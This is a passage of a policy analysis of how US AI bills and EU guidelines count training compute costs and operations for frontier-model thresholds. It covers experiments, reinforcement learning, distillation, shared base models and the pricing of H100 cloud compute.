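Michigan's bill can also count some experiments as separate models, because its $100 million total has no minimum size for each model. A medium-sized test model that the company trained on broad data and never released can count if it is a foundation model. A broken model from a failed run might not qualify, since it may not be adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

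None of the bills' cost definitions mentions data. Developers use existing models to score and filter text, and increasingly to write it. For Olmo 3, this took another 4.9 million hours on AMD chips, which Morrison and colleagues leave out of the 8.34 million because the two kinds of chip are not comparable. As part of the filtering, the team had a model attempt practice problems and removed those it solved too often to learn from. This work shaped the final model through the data. If "trained using" covered the computing involved, it would be hard to explain why the phrase did not also cover the computing that other people used to produce text on the web.

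### Where the final run begins and ends

Print B does not define "final training run". The natural meaning is the run that produced the released model, though it is unclear whether that includes post-training. The phrase could also be read literally as the last run in time. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be part of post-training, all of which cost $10,000. A court would almost certainly reject the literal reading, because hardly any model would then reach $100 million.

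Restarts make it harder to decide which days of computing count. During a long run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. If something goes wrong, engineers return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to a checkpoint when training V3.

Take a developer that uses 30,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, or $1.44 million a day. After 45 days, its engineers discover that faulty data entered the run on day 30. They return to the checkpoint from day 30 and train for another 50 days. The final run could cost:

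- $72 million, counting only the 50 days after the restart.
- $115 million, counting the 80 days of training that remain in the released model.
- $137 million, counting all 95 days.

With 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, even the last 50 days exceed 10^26 operations, so whether the model is covered depends on its cost. The $72 million figure is the hardest to defend, since the released model still contains the results of the first 30 days. If that figure were acceptable, any developer could lower a model's calculated cost by stopping a run and relaunching it under a new name. The other two figures differ only in whether they include the 15 wasted days. Those days were part of the same run, so the wording of print B supports including them.

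A similar problem arises when a developer starts from a model it already has. Kyutai built Moshi's main model from the parameters of Helium, its own text model. Training Helium took 57% of the computing in all of Moshi's final runs, and the main model's pre-training took 37%. Treating Helium as a separate, earlier model would cut the final cost by more than half. Print B does not address this case.

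Developers also test a model repeatedly while it trains, often on the same chips. López-Rauhut and colleagues report that periodic evaluation took 7.2% of the computing in Kyutai's runs, and a lighter check called validation took 2.8%. Excluding both would reduce the cost of a $108 million run to $97 million. Print B's wording supports counting both, because it includes computing used "in" the run and does not require that every hour update the model.

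Even a developer with good records can arrive at two different costs for the same models. Morrison and colleagues attribute about 1.22 million chip-hours to the final runs of the two 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, which comes to $2.45 million at $2 per chip-hour. The models' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), uses the same price and gives $2.75 million, 12% more. The difference is probably because the report bases its figure on elapsed training time, in which it includes trial runs to choose post-training settings and pauses to check saved models. A 12% difference would take a developer with a $95 million run over the threshold.

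### Rival definitions

Researchers, developers and regulators have proposed several ways to decide which computing counts, mostly for thresholds expressed in operations. The choice depends largely on what the threshold is supposed to measure.

The narrowest proposal is the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. It treats computing as a stand-in for a model's capability. It would leave out discarded versions and branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. It counts parts as one model if the developer trained them together, at least partly, "end-to-end". If a developer combines several separately trained models and then trains the result further, all of their computing counts, so Helium's computing would count toward Moshi's total. A chatbot and a safety filter that the developer never trained together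 remain two models. The brief would also accept shortcuts that change the total by less than 5%.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier reply that these exclusions would let developers strategically omit large parts of their work. They would count all the computing used in the project. For example, a developer could train four versions of a model halfway, compare them and finish only the best. The comparison improves the released model, but excluding discarded branches would leave three of the four half-runs out of the count. The result would also depend on which versions the developer chose to call discarded.

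Casper and colleagues make two exceptions. One is for open resources that already existed, so a startup that builds on a free model does not have to count the cost of training it. The other is for work purely on safety, which a developer might otherwise cut to stay below the threshold. The safety exception would be difficult to apply, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful, and the developer would have a reason to describe it as safety work. The FRONTIER Act has no exception for safety, so spending on security and evaluation brings a company closer to being subject to the bill's duties.

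The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a middle position. When a developer checks whether a model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, it should generally count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission includes:

- any computing that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters
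- the generation of synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples that the developer throws away
- the training of earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point.

The developer may leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluation and other purely diagnostic work, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave)
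- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them
- the training of a larger model used for distillation, and of auxiliary models such as those that score answers
- operations repeated to save memory.

Under the Commission's approach, if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the full set to find those ten. If the experiment fails and the developer keeps none, the computing does not have to be counted. Developers may object to the record-keeping, since they rarely put a whole generated dataset into training and may not have tracked which batch each text came from. The Commission's 30% margin of error eases this burden. But excluding synthetic data altogether would leave a large amount of computing uncounted, as the Olmo 3 figures show. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based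 AI policies* argues more generally that adding up pre-training and post-training misses other uses of computing that improve a model.

Expert advice has moved toward counting more computing. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended counting mainly the large pre-training run, partly to avoid a new measurement after every round of fine-tuning. A year later, Heim wrote a report for the Commission's research centre, also called *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), with Erben, Negele and a fourth author. They proposed counting by default all computing that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, with specific exclusions, and remarked that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. Their rule would still leave out an abandoned run, because the developer never deploys the resulting model.

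The case for leaving out failed experiments is strong when a threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, because two identical models pose the same danger even if one took ten attempts and the other took one. Denain and Wu add that a company that learns from the leaders' results could reproduce those results for a fraction of the original cost. A threshold that counted experiments could therefore cover the leader but exempt an imitator with an equally capable model.

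However, the dollar thresholds were also meant to spare small companies, and total spending is the better measure for that purpose. A company that can afford $900 million of experiments before a $95 million final run is not a small company. Counting experiments and failed runs is also more practical than it may seem. Kyutai, a young laboratory, had logs of 3,534 separate runs, and Morrison and colleagues present their own accounts as evidence that detailed reporting is feasible.

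The more serious difficulty is that experiments often serve several models. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on experiments and then trains three models for $60 million each. Dividing the cost of the experiments equally brings each model to $160 million, which exceeds the threshold. Assigning it all to the first model brings that model to $360 million and leaves the other two at $60 million. A threshold for a single model therefore needs a rule for dividing the cost of experiments, but none of the bills has one. A threshold for the developer's total spending, like the FRONTIER Act's, doesn't require such a rule.

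## Whether post-training, reinforcement learning and distillation count

Even leaving aside experiments and failed runs, a developer trains a released model in several stages. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training turns the base model into a usable product. Post-training used to take so little computing that a cost rule could ignore it, and DeepSeek spent only 0.2% of V3's chip-hours on it. For some models released in 2026, post-training takes more than half of the computing.

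### How reinforcement learning uses computing

The simplest kind of post-training is fine-tuning on examples. The developer collects good answers written by people or other models and adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to produce them. The arithmetic is the same as in pre-training, so fine-tuning is plainly training.

Reinforcement learning works in a loop:

1. The model writes several answers to a problem, such as a math question or a programming task.
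2. A program or another model scores each answer.
3. The training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The adjusted model attempts the next problems.

Only the third step changes the model. In the first step, the model does what it does for customers, and Morrison and colleagues describe this part of their system as functionally identical to large-scale deployment. A developer can therefore argue that much of the computing in reinforcement learning is use of the model rather than training.

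The amount of computing this argument would exclude depends on the unit of measurement. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each token the model generates and six for training on that token, so generating the answers takes a quarter of the operations. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also counts a pass through a separate reference model, which lowers the share to a fifth.

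Writing answers takes a much larger share of chip-hours than of operations. A model writes one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's capacity unused, but it can train on a finished answer all at once. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues found that writing answers took 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to that model. At their estimate of 600 watts per chip, and without the data center's overhead, that is about 68,000 of 97,000 chip-hours, or 70%. The chips that updated the parameters were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for answers. Whether writing answers counts as training therefore matters much more to a cost test than to an operations test.

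Scoring can also take a lot of computing if a large model does it. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, calculates operations by the European Commission's guidelines. It includes the computing done by 32 chips that ran a judging model throughout each reinforcement learning stage. The guidelines let a developer leave out the computing used to train such a judge.

### How large the share has become

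OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have apparently not published the share of their training computing that goes to reinforcement learning. The clearest figures come from smaller developers, including Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and a series of models called Composer. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor reports that post-training took more computing than pre-training the base model. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of that model's training computing went to work done after the base model.

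| Model | Share of computing after the base model | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% | All post-training, in chip-hours |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (2025) | 8% | Preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in chip-hours |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | Over 50% | All post-training |
| Composer 2 (March 2026) | About 75% | Further pre-training on code, and reinforcement learning |
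| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | 85% | Additional training and reinforcement learning |

The first two figures come from chip-hours that the developers reported. Cursor published the Composer figures without specifying whether "compute" means operations or chip-hours. It also had a reason to emphasize its own contribution to Composer 2, because users had just discovered that the base was Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Olmo 3 share covers only final runs. If development is included, reinforcement learning took about 17% of the chip-hours used for the Olmo 3 family.

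There is only indirect evidence of how much of the largest developers' computing goes to post-training. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well its base models predict text. The measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of the progress in those years came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the same shift. But progress doesn't translate directly into a share of computing, and OpenAI's base models began improving again with GPT-5.3. Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that over half of its training work involves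 reinforcement learning, but this figure doesn't measure how developers use their computing.

Reinforcement learning's share of a model's training operations understates its share of the cost, because it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20% utilization for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation in reinforcement learning takes twice as many chip-hours as one in pre-training. If a third of a model's operations were reinforcement learning and the rest were pre-training, reinforcement learning would make up half of the compute cost.

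### Is reinforcement learning part of the "final training run"?

The New York State Senate's print B of the RAISE Act counts computing used in "the final training run of a model". Suppose a developer spends $70 million pre-training a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations, using 8-bit arithmetic. It then spends $60 million on reinforcement learning, 70% of it on generating answers and 30% on updating the model's parameters. The compute cost is $70 million if only pre-training counts and $88 million if the parameter updates also count, and neither is enough to make the model a frontier model. If everything counts, the cost is $130 million and the model qualifies.

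The main argument for including reinforcement learning is that it produces the model the developer releases. The public may never see the earlier version that pre-training produces. The word "final" replaced broader wording in print A, and its obvious use is to exclude experiments and abandoned attempts. Nothing in print B suggests that the drafters wanted to separate the stages of a successful project. A rule that stopped at pre-training would also exclude most of the computing used to make a model like Composer 2.5.

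There is also a reasonable case for excluding post-training. The phrase refers to one "run", while engineers usually start post-training as a separate job with its own settings, often on different chips. Print B also prices the computing "at the start of training", which suits one continuous run better than a series of stages spread over months. Later laws distinguish an "original training run" from subsequent reinforcement learning, which would have been unnecessary if an ordinary training run already included it.

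That last point is weaker than it looks, because drafters often add words just to prevent a dispute. The better reading is that the final run includes every stage that led directly to the released parameters. Otherwise, a developer could lower its compute cost by moving work from pre-training to post-training without changing the finished model's abilities.

A separate dispute is whether the computing used to write the answers counts. Dwarkesh's *The sample efficiency black hole* describes reinforcement learning as a kind of synthetic data generation, followed by training on the best results. Print B probably leaves out synthetic data that a developer produces before the run, so a developer could argue that it leaves out these answers too. But the model being trained writes the answers during the run, and each update changes what it writes next, so the computing is "used in" the run in the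 ordinary sense of those words.

A developer can have a model write a million answers, keep the correct ones, and fine-tune the model on them a week later. Repeating this ten times closely resembles reinforcement learning, but each batch of answers exists before the training that uses it. Print B gives no way to decide how short the gap between writing the answers and training on them must be.

Cursor's practice is even harder to classify. The company deploys versions of Composer, uses customers' interactions to score the answers, and releases an improved version several times a day. Many of the answers used for training are therefore ones that customers requested, and counting them would make ordinary customer service a training cost. A model that changes every few hours also has no final run in the usual sense. The most workable approach would be to count the parameter updates and exclude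 answers that Cursor would have generated anyway.

### Bills that include later training expressly

California avoided much of this difficulty in SB 53, but only for counting operations. The act counts the computing for both the first training run and later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A model pre-trained with 8 × 10^25 operations therefore becomes a frontier model once later training adds more than 2 × 10^25. Computing "for" reinforcement learning most naturally means the whole loop, including the computing used to generate the model's answers.

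New York adopted the same approach when it replaced print B's cost test. Its amended law counts later modifications together with the original training run, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also describes the count in both states as cumulative.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats California's clause for its operations test, except that it refers to any other "substantial modification". The bill defines this term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters, which requires no training. The definition seems to belong to the bill's rules on risk assessments, and it makes the end of the clause hard to apply. This problem does not affect fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because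 the clause names them.

The classification of reinforcement learning hardly matters for the FRONTIER Act's spending test, because the test covers development in general and so counts all four steps of the loop. It would probably also count spending on environments, the simulated tasks and scoring programs that developers build or buy for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. That sum could by itself meet the $1 billion spending condition for the FRONTIER Act's lower tier, but very little of it would be compute cost under RAISE.

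The state bills without an operations test are less explicit. Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's amendments to HB 3506 count the computing a person used to develop a foundation model. A developer could hardly claim that development ended before the stage that made the product usable. The original HB 3506 uses "trained", which supports including reinforcement learning but leaves more room to dispute the answers. Under Illinois's SB 3444, being covered is an advantage, so a developer would argue for including everything.

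### SB 1047's test for fine-tuned models

In AGORA's text of SB 1047, the lower test for fine-tuned models (3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million) applies only to the fine-tuning and excludes the cost of the original model. If a company spends $12 million adapting a $200 million model, only the $12 million counts toward the cost threshold. The fine-tuning meets the test only if it also reaches the operations threshold.

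For reinforcement learning, the operations test is very hard to meet. At 12.5% utilization, the middle of Epoch AI's range, 3 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic take 67 million H100 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, reaching the threshold would cost $135 million. Even at 20% utilization, it would cost $84 million. A company could therefore spend heavily to make a much more capable version of another developer's model, and the bill would still treat that version as a derivative of the original, not as a new covered model.

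The definition of a derivative has a gap for cheaply fine-tuned copies. It covers unmodified copies, copies with changes unrelated to fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. It also covers copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning costs more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is not a derivative unless it is also combined with other software. This is probably a drafting mistake, since cheap fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

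The definitions are also unclear about a developer that trains its own model further. SB 1047 defines fine-tuning as adjusting "a trained covered model" or a derivative of one. Suppose a developer spends $90 million on a base model and then $25 million on reinforcement learning. The base model costs too little to be a covered model, so the later work is not fine-tuning under the bill. The $25 million must either count toward the main $100 million test or not count at all. The phrase "trained using" supports counting it, which brings the total to $115 million.

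### RAISE's test for distilled models

Distillation makes a smaller model, the student, from a larger one, the teacher. Under print B, a student must meet several conditions besides the $5 million minimum to be a frontier model. The teacher must have passed the $100 million and 10^26 tests, so a model distilled from a student does not qualify. The student must have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher, and the developer must have used a supervised learning technique.

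Print B does not define supervised learning. The term normally means training on examples with known answers, which covers a student model that learns to reproduce a teacher model's text. If the student generates its own answers and the teacher only scores them, the method is reinforcement learning, and the clause probably does not apply. A developer could transfer much of the same ability with either method.

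The cost of training the teacher is not part of the student's compute cost, because it belongs to the final run of a different model. Counting it would also make the bill's $5 million test for students redundant, because every qualifying teacher costs more than $100 million and so every student would pass.

Whether the cost of running the teacher counts is less clear. Developers commonly have the teacher write a collection of text first and train the student on it afterward. That computing comes before the student's run and probably does not count. In another method, the teacher runs alongside the student and supplies its probabilities for each next token, so the teacher's chips are in use during the run. If training the student costs $4 million and running the teacher costs $2 million, the compute cost would be $4 million under the first method and $6 million under the second.

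Casper and colleagues would count the computing used to train the teacher model, because a developer could otherwise move most of a project's cost into a model outside the count. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost leaves out DeepSeek-R1. Their rule is reasonable for measuring the cost of a whole project, but if it were used with a threshold for each model, it would cover every small student model of a $100 million teacher, including ones that cost a few hundred dollars to make.

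Critics have sometimes overstated the reach of the $5 million test. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warns that a startup with $30 million in capital would have to write a safety protocol after spending $5 million on distillation. Under print B, such a startup would have no duties, because its total spending would be far below $100 million. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz cited an estimate by OpenAI's o3-pro model that probably no existing distilled model met the test, and that about six companies besides the frontier developers would pass $5 million by 2029. These estimates came from a chatbot, but they suggest that the clause was likely to affect few companies.

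### Several models built on one base

Developers often build several products from one base model. The two larger Olmo 3 models share a base that took 1.12 million chip-hours to train, or $2.24 million at $2 per chip-hour. Separate post-training then cost $193,000 for the reasoning version and $14,000 for the version that answers directly. If the base were not counted, the second version would appear to have cost only $14,000 to train.

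None of the bills explains how to treat the cost of a base model shared by several models. This matters for a developer that spends $90 million on a base model and then uses it to make a reasoning model for $25 million, a coding model for $15 million and a chat model for $3 million.

| Treatment of the base | Reasoning model | Coding model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in full for each model | $115M | $105M | $93M |
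| Counted once, for the reasoning model | $115M | $15M | $3M |
| Divided equally | $55M | $45M | $33M |
| Not counted | $25M | $15M | $3M |

Counting the base's full cost toward each model best suits a threshold that applies to single models, because each of the three required all of the computing used to train the base. Dividing the cost equally among them would let the developer avoid the threshold by releasing more versions. Counting it only once would make coverage depend on which model the developer chooses to put first.

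The first method awkwardly covers the coding model but not the chat model, even though nearly all of their training is the same. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers could regulate developers or families of models instead, partly to avoid repeating assessments for closely related models.

A developer's total needs different treatment, because adding up the costs of models that share a base counts that base more than once. Adding the first row of the table gives $313 million, but the developer used only $133 million of computing. This does not affect its status under print B, since both amounts exceed $100 million. The difference could matter for distilled models. Suppose a company trains a $40 million base on the outputs of another company's frontier model, then makes three versions for $1 million each. If all three qualify as distilled models, each costs $41 million, and simple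 addition gives $123 million, although the company has spent only $43 million. Print B counts what a developer "has spent" in aggregate, which supports counting the base once. Michigan's bill refers to a "total quantity of computing power", which should also include each chip-hour only once.

### A base from another company

Cursor did not pay to train Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. Suppose a company in the same position used $90 million of its own computing. If that made up three-quarters of the total, as with Composer 2, the base model would add $30 million, for a total of $120 million. If it made up 85%, as with Composer 2.5, the base model would add about $16 million, for a total of about $106 million. In both cases, the company passes $100 million only if another company's computing counts.

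Under most of the cost rules, a company that builds on a downloaded base model probably wouldn't count the cost of training the base. Print B refers to the "cost incurred to pay for compute", as assessed by the person doing the training, and a company that downloads a base has incurred no such cost for it. Under SB 1047, a developer is someone who performs the initial training with enough computing power, or who fine-tunes a covered model heavily enough. The Michigan bill's test depends on what a person has developed. The argument for counting the base is that these bills measure the cost of a model, and a model is no less dangerous if two companies made it.

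Casper and colleagues' exception for open resources has the same result. They make it partly because it is hard to find out what open models cost to train, but they see two ways to abuse it. A developer could release its own half-finished base model and then leave it out of the count, so they would still count anything the developer had released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. Two companies could also split one project between them, so Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer.

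RAISE and SB 1047 have a similar safeguard, because both define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert". Cursor and Moonshot probably would not qualify. Although Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 as part of "an authorized commercial partnership", in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the model is open, and permission to use a finished model is much less than a joint plan to train one. If the companies had agreed in advance that one would pre-train and the other post-train, the case for adding their costs would be strong.

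SB 53 is clearer on this. The original training run counts toward a model's operations no matter who performed it, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to exceed 10^26 operations. A startup that lightly fine-tunes an open frontier model is therefore not a frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act omits the wording about the developer's own use. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, and a regulator could try to count the base model's operations in that quantity.

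Even then, the spending test would protect the startup, because it counts only amounts that a developer and its affiliates paid or came to owe. Cursor's total would include its fees to Fireworks AI, whose platform Cursor uses for reinforcement learning with Kimi K2.5, according to Moonshot. It would probably also include any license fee to Moonshot, but not what Moonshot spent on training the base model.

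## Finding a market price for cloud computing

A developer under a market-price rule must decide which chip-hours count and then price them. In October 2026, an hour on an H100 cost anywhere from under $1.40 to over $12, depending on the seller and the terms.

The chosen price per chip-hour can determine whether a training run's cost reaches $100 million. On H100s at 40% utilization, a 16-bit run of slightly more than 10^26 operations takes 70 million chip-hours and costs $100 million at $1.42 per chip-hour. An 8-bit run of that size takes 35 million chip-hours and costs $100 million at $2.85 per chip-hour.

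### What the adjectives require

SB 1047 uses the "average market prices of cloud compute". "Average" rules out picking one convenient seller, but it doesn't specify a mean or a median, or how to weight each price. "Market" points to prices at which buyers and sellers actually trade, so privately negotiated contracts should count, and a list price that nobody pays is poor evidence. Since the developer's assessment only had to be reasonable, a documented and defensible method would probably have been enough, even if the Attorney General preferred another.

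The RAISE Act adds the word "published" and limits the prices to those in the United States. The state can check published prices more easily, but the added word seems to exclude the private contracts under which most large buyers rent. A developer could argue that these contract prices also count as published, because research firms survey the contracts and publish the results. That reading is plausible, but the phrase more naturally means an average of the prices that sellers themselves publish.

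Michigan's HB 4668, Illinois's HB 3506 and the March 2025 version of SB 53 refer to "prevailing" market prices. In ordinary English, a prevailing price is the one that most buyers currently pay. Federal law on construction wages uses the word similarly. The prevailing wage is a single rate if enough workers in a trade receive it, and a weighted average otherwise. The Illinois amendments also suggest that "prevailing" and "average" differ, because they use "prevailing" for the $5 million test and "average" for the $100 million test. If most chip-hours are sold under long contracts, the prevailing price is a contract price, even if many higher list prices appear online.

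### The spread for one chip

The consultancy IntuitionLabs updated its *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) in October 2026, taking the current prices from the providers' own price lists as of October 10. The table applies some of these prices to the two runs. It also includes a range for one-year contracts in April 2026, from the price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry.

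| Seller and terms | Price per chip-hour | 16-bit run (70 million hours) | 8-bit run (35 million hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, eight-chip machine, on demand | $12.29 | $860M | $430M |
| Google, on demand | $11.06 | $774M | $387M |
| Oracle, on demand | $10.00 | $700M | $350M |
| AWS, on demand | $6.88 | $482M | $241M |
| CoreWeave, on demand | $6.16 | $431M | $216M |
| AWS, prepaid reservation | $5.97 | $418M | $209M |
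| Lambda, reserved cluster | $5.54–6.16 | $388–431M | $194–216M |
| Google, reservation for fixed dates | $5.20 | $364M | $182M |
| Nebius, on demand | $4.50 | $315M | $158M |
| Lambda, eight-chip machine, on demand | $3.99 | $279M | $140M |
| Runpod, community hosts | $2.69 | $188M | $94M |
| One-year contracts, April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $147–189M | $74–95M |
| Azure, eight-chip machine, interruptible | $2.27 | $159M | $79M |
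| Vast.ai marketplace, lowest offer | $1.68 | $118M | $59M |
| Azure, one-chip machine, interruptible | $1.29 | $90M | $45M |

An earlier survey, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), found almost the same range in July, from $1.38 to $12.29. In October Nebius also advertised interruptible capacity from $0.79.

The choice of price hardly matters for the 16-bit run, which costs less than $100 million only at the lowest interruptible rates, such as Azure's rate for a single-chip machine. Nobody could train a frontier model on 30,000 separate machines like that. The 8-bit run costs more than $100 million at every on-demand or reserved price that the established cloud companies post, but less at the contract and marketplace prices.

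### Choices behind an average

On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. Reserved customers commit to a period of days to years and often prepay. Interruptible customers, also called spot customers, use spare chips that the seller can take back at short notice.

These terms can matter as much as the choice of seller. Azure's eight-chip machine costs about 36% less than the on-demand price with a one-year reservation and 56% less with a three-year one. Interruptible chips are usually the cheapest, but Google charged $6.29 for them in October, more than the $5.20 for reserving the same machine on fixed dates. They are also poorly suited to large training runs, because thousands of chips have to work in step and losing a few can halt the rest until engineers restart from a checkpoint. None of the bills expressly excludes interruptible prices, but a developer who used them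 for a run of this size would have trouble calling the result reasonable.

The next choice is which sellers to include, because the largest cloud companies (hyperscalers) charge much more on demand than specialist providers of AI chips (neoclouds). The table below averages the on-demand list prices of eight sellers: the hyperscalers AWS, Google, Azure and Oracle, and the neoclouds CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and Runpod. The Runpod price is $3.99, for its own data-center service.

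| Average | Price per chip-hour | 16-bit run | 8-bit run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four large clouds | $10.06 | $704M | $352M |
| Mean of all eight | $7.36 | $515M | $258M |
| Median of all eight | $6.52 | $456M | $228M |
| Mean of the four specialists | $4.66 | $326M | $163M |

Both runs cost more than $100 million in every row, so if a developer has accepted on-demand list prices, the choice of average doesn't change the result. It would matter under a bill without an operations test. A Michigan developer that used 20 million H100 chip-hours in a year would have a total cost of $201 million at the large clouds' mean price and $93 million at the specialists' mean price.

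Even a simple average depends on what the developer treats as one price. Keenable (2026) compared H100 prices using 38 records from providers' pages and 2,366 from the hyperscalers' structured price data. If every record counted equally, the hyperscalers would have about 98% of the weight. Averaging by seller avoids this but requires one representative price for each seller. AWS charges $6.88 in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon but $8.60 in Northern California. Azure's single-chip machine costs $6.98, little more than half the price per chip of its eight-chip machine.

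Weighting prices by volume would come closest to what a typical chip-hour costs, but the volumes are mostly private, and the result depends heavily on them. If contracts at $2.40 account for 90% of chip-hours and the rest sell at the eight-seller mean of $7.36, the weighted average is $2.90 and the 8-bit run costs $101 million. If contracts account for 95%, the average falls to $2.65 and the cost to $93 million.

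Cloud companies sell storage and data transfer as separate products, so "cloud compute" most naturally excludes those fees. The network between servers belongs in the price, because a large run cannot work without it. Lambda's reserved clusters, which start at 16 chips, cost 39 to 54% more per chip than its ordinary eight-chip machine. Part of that premium probably pays for the faster network and part for guaranteed availability. A developer that prices a 30,000-chip run at the rate for a single machine therefore leaves out the cost of the network the run needs.

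The developer also has to match the price to the version of the chip. In its own data-center service, Runpod charges $2.89 for the PCIe version of the H100, 28% less than the $3.99 it charges for the SXM version. But the PCIe version is slower, so the 16-bit run would need 92 million chip-hours on it and cost $266 million, only 5% less than the $279 million it would cost on SXM chips. Multiplying SXM chip-hours by the PCIe price would give $202 million, which is too low for either version.

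### How the rental price indexes work

Several companies produce indexes that reduce these prices to a single figure. An index saves the developer from collecting prices, but the companies have already made the choices above, and they have made them differently.

SemiAnalysis publishes two price series for the H100. One is a composite index, an hourly weighted mean of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, with the most weight on the hyperscalers. Each provider contributes at most one price an hour, and the software rejects implausible jumps. In the spring of 2026 the composite stood at $2.82, far below any hyperscaler's on-demand price despite the weight on hyperscalers. This is probably because SemiAnalysis prefers sources whose prices change to static price lists, and blends in its survey of contracts.

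The second series tracks one-year contracts. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. It checks the answers against transaction data and deals it arranges itself. This lets it see prices that aren't published, but arranging deals also gives it a business interest in the market it measures.

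Silicon Data publishes a daily index of on-demand rental rates. At its launch, Silicon Data (2025) said the index draws on 3.5 million price points from rental platforms and adjusts for differences between H100 configurations. *Silicon Data GPU Rental Index*, an unofficial reference guide, reports that the company tracks neoclouds, at about $2.60, separately from hyperscalers, at about $7.40. Anyone who cites a Silicon Data price therefore has to specify the tier, because the 8-bit run costs $91 million at the neocloud rate and $259 million at the hyperscaler rate.

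The third publisher, Ornn, uses only completed transactions, according to ICE (2026), the exchange company that plans to build futures on Ornn's index. This avoids list prices that nobody pays. But the transactions are spot deals, so the index doesn't measure the long contracts that make up most of the market, and a few unusual trades can move it.

In late May 2026 the two indexes diverged. The reference guide describes a chart from Silicon Data's head of research in which Silicon Data's H100 index rose gently to $2.64, while Ornn's jumped to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63. The 8-bit run costs $112 million at $3.20 and $92 million at $2.64. The guide attributes the jump to Ornn's narrower data, an explanation that favors Silicon Data. Ornn could equally argue that trade prices reflect sudden shortages and list prices don't, since providers change their on-demand prices only occasionally.

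The most fully documented method is CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), which sets out every step but is still a draft that the company's oversight body has not approved. The index would average on-demand list prices for a single H100 from 15 providers, none of them hyperscalers. Each listing would count equally, but no provider could have more than 25% of the weight, so a marketplace with 60 of 100 listings would count for a quarter of the index. The index would exclude a provider whose average price moves by more than 33% from its last accepted value or differs by more than 60% from the median, and readmit it once its price is within 30% of the median. This removes errors, but it could also exclude a provider that had actually raised its prices.

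The indexes therefore differ mostly because they measure different things. A single chip available today, a year's use of a cluster and a hyperscaler's list price are different products, even though the chip is the same.

### Could a futures index serve as the legal price?

Exchanges want to use these indexes to settle futures, which are contracts that pay out according to a later price. If regulators accept an index for that purpose, a legislature or court might accept it too. As of early December 2026, neither of the two large exchange groups that announced such futures had launched them.

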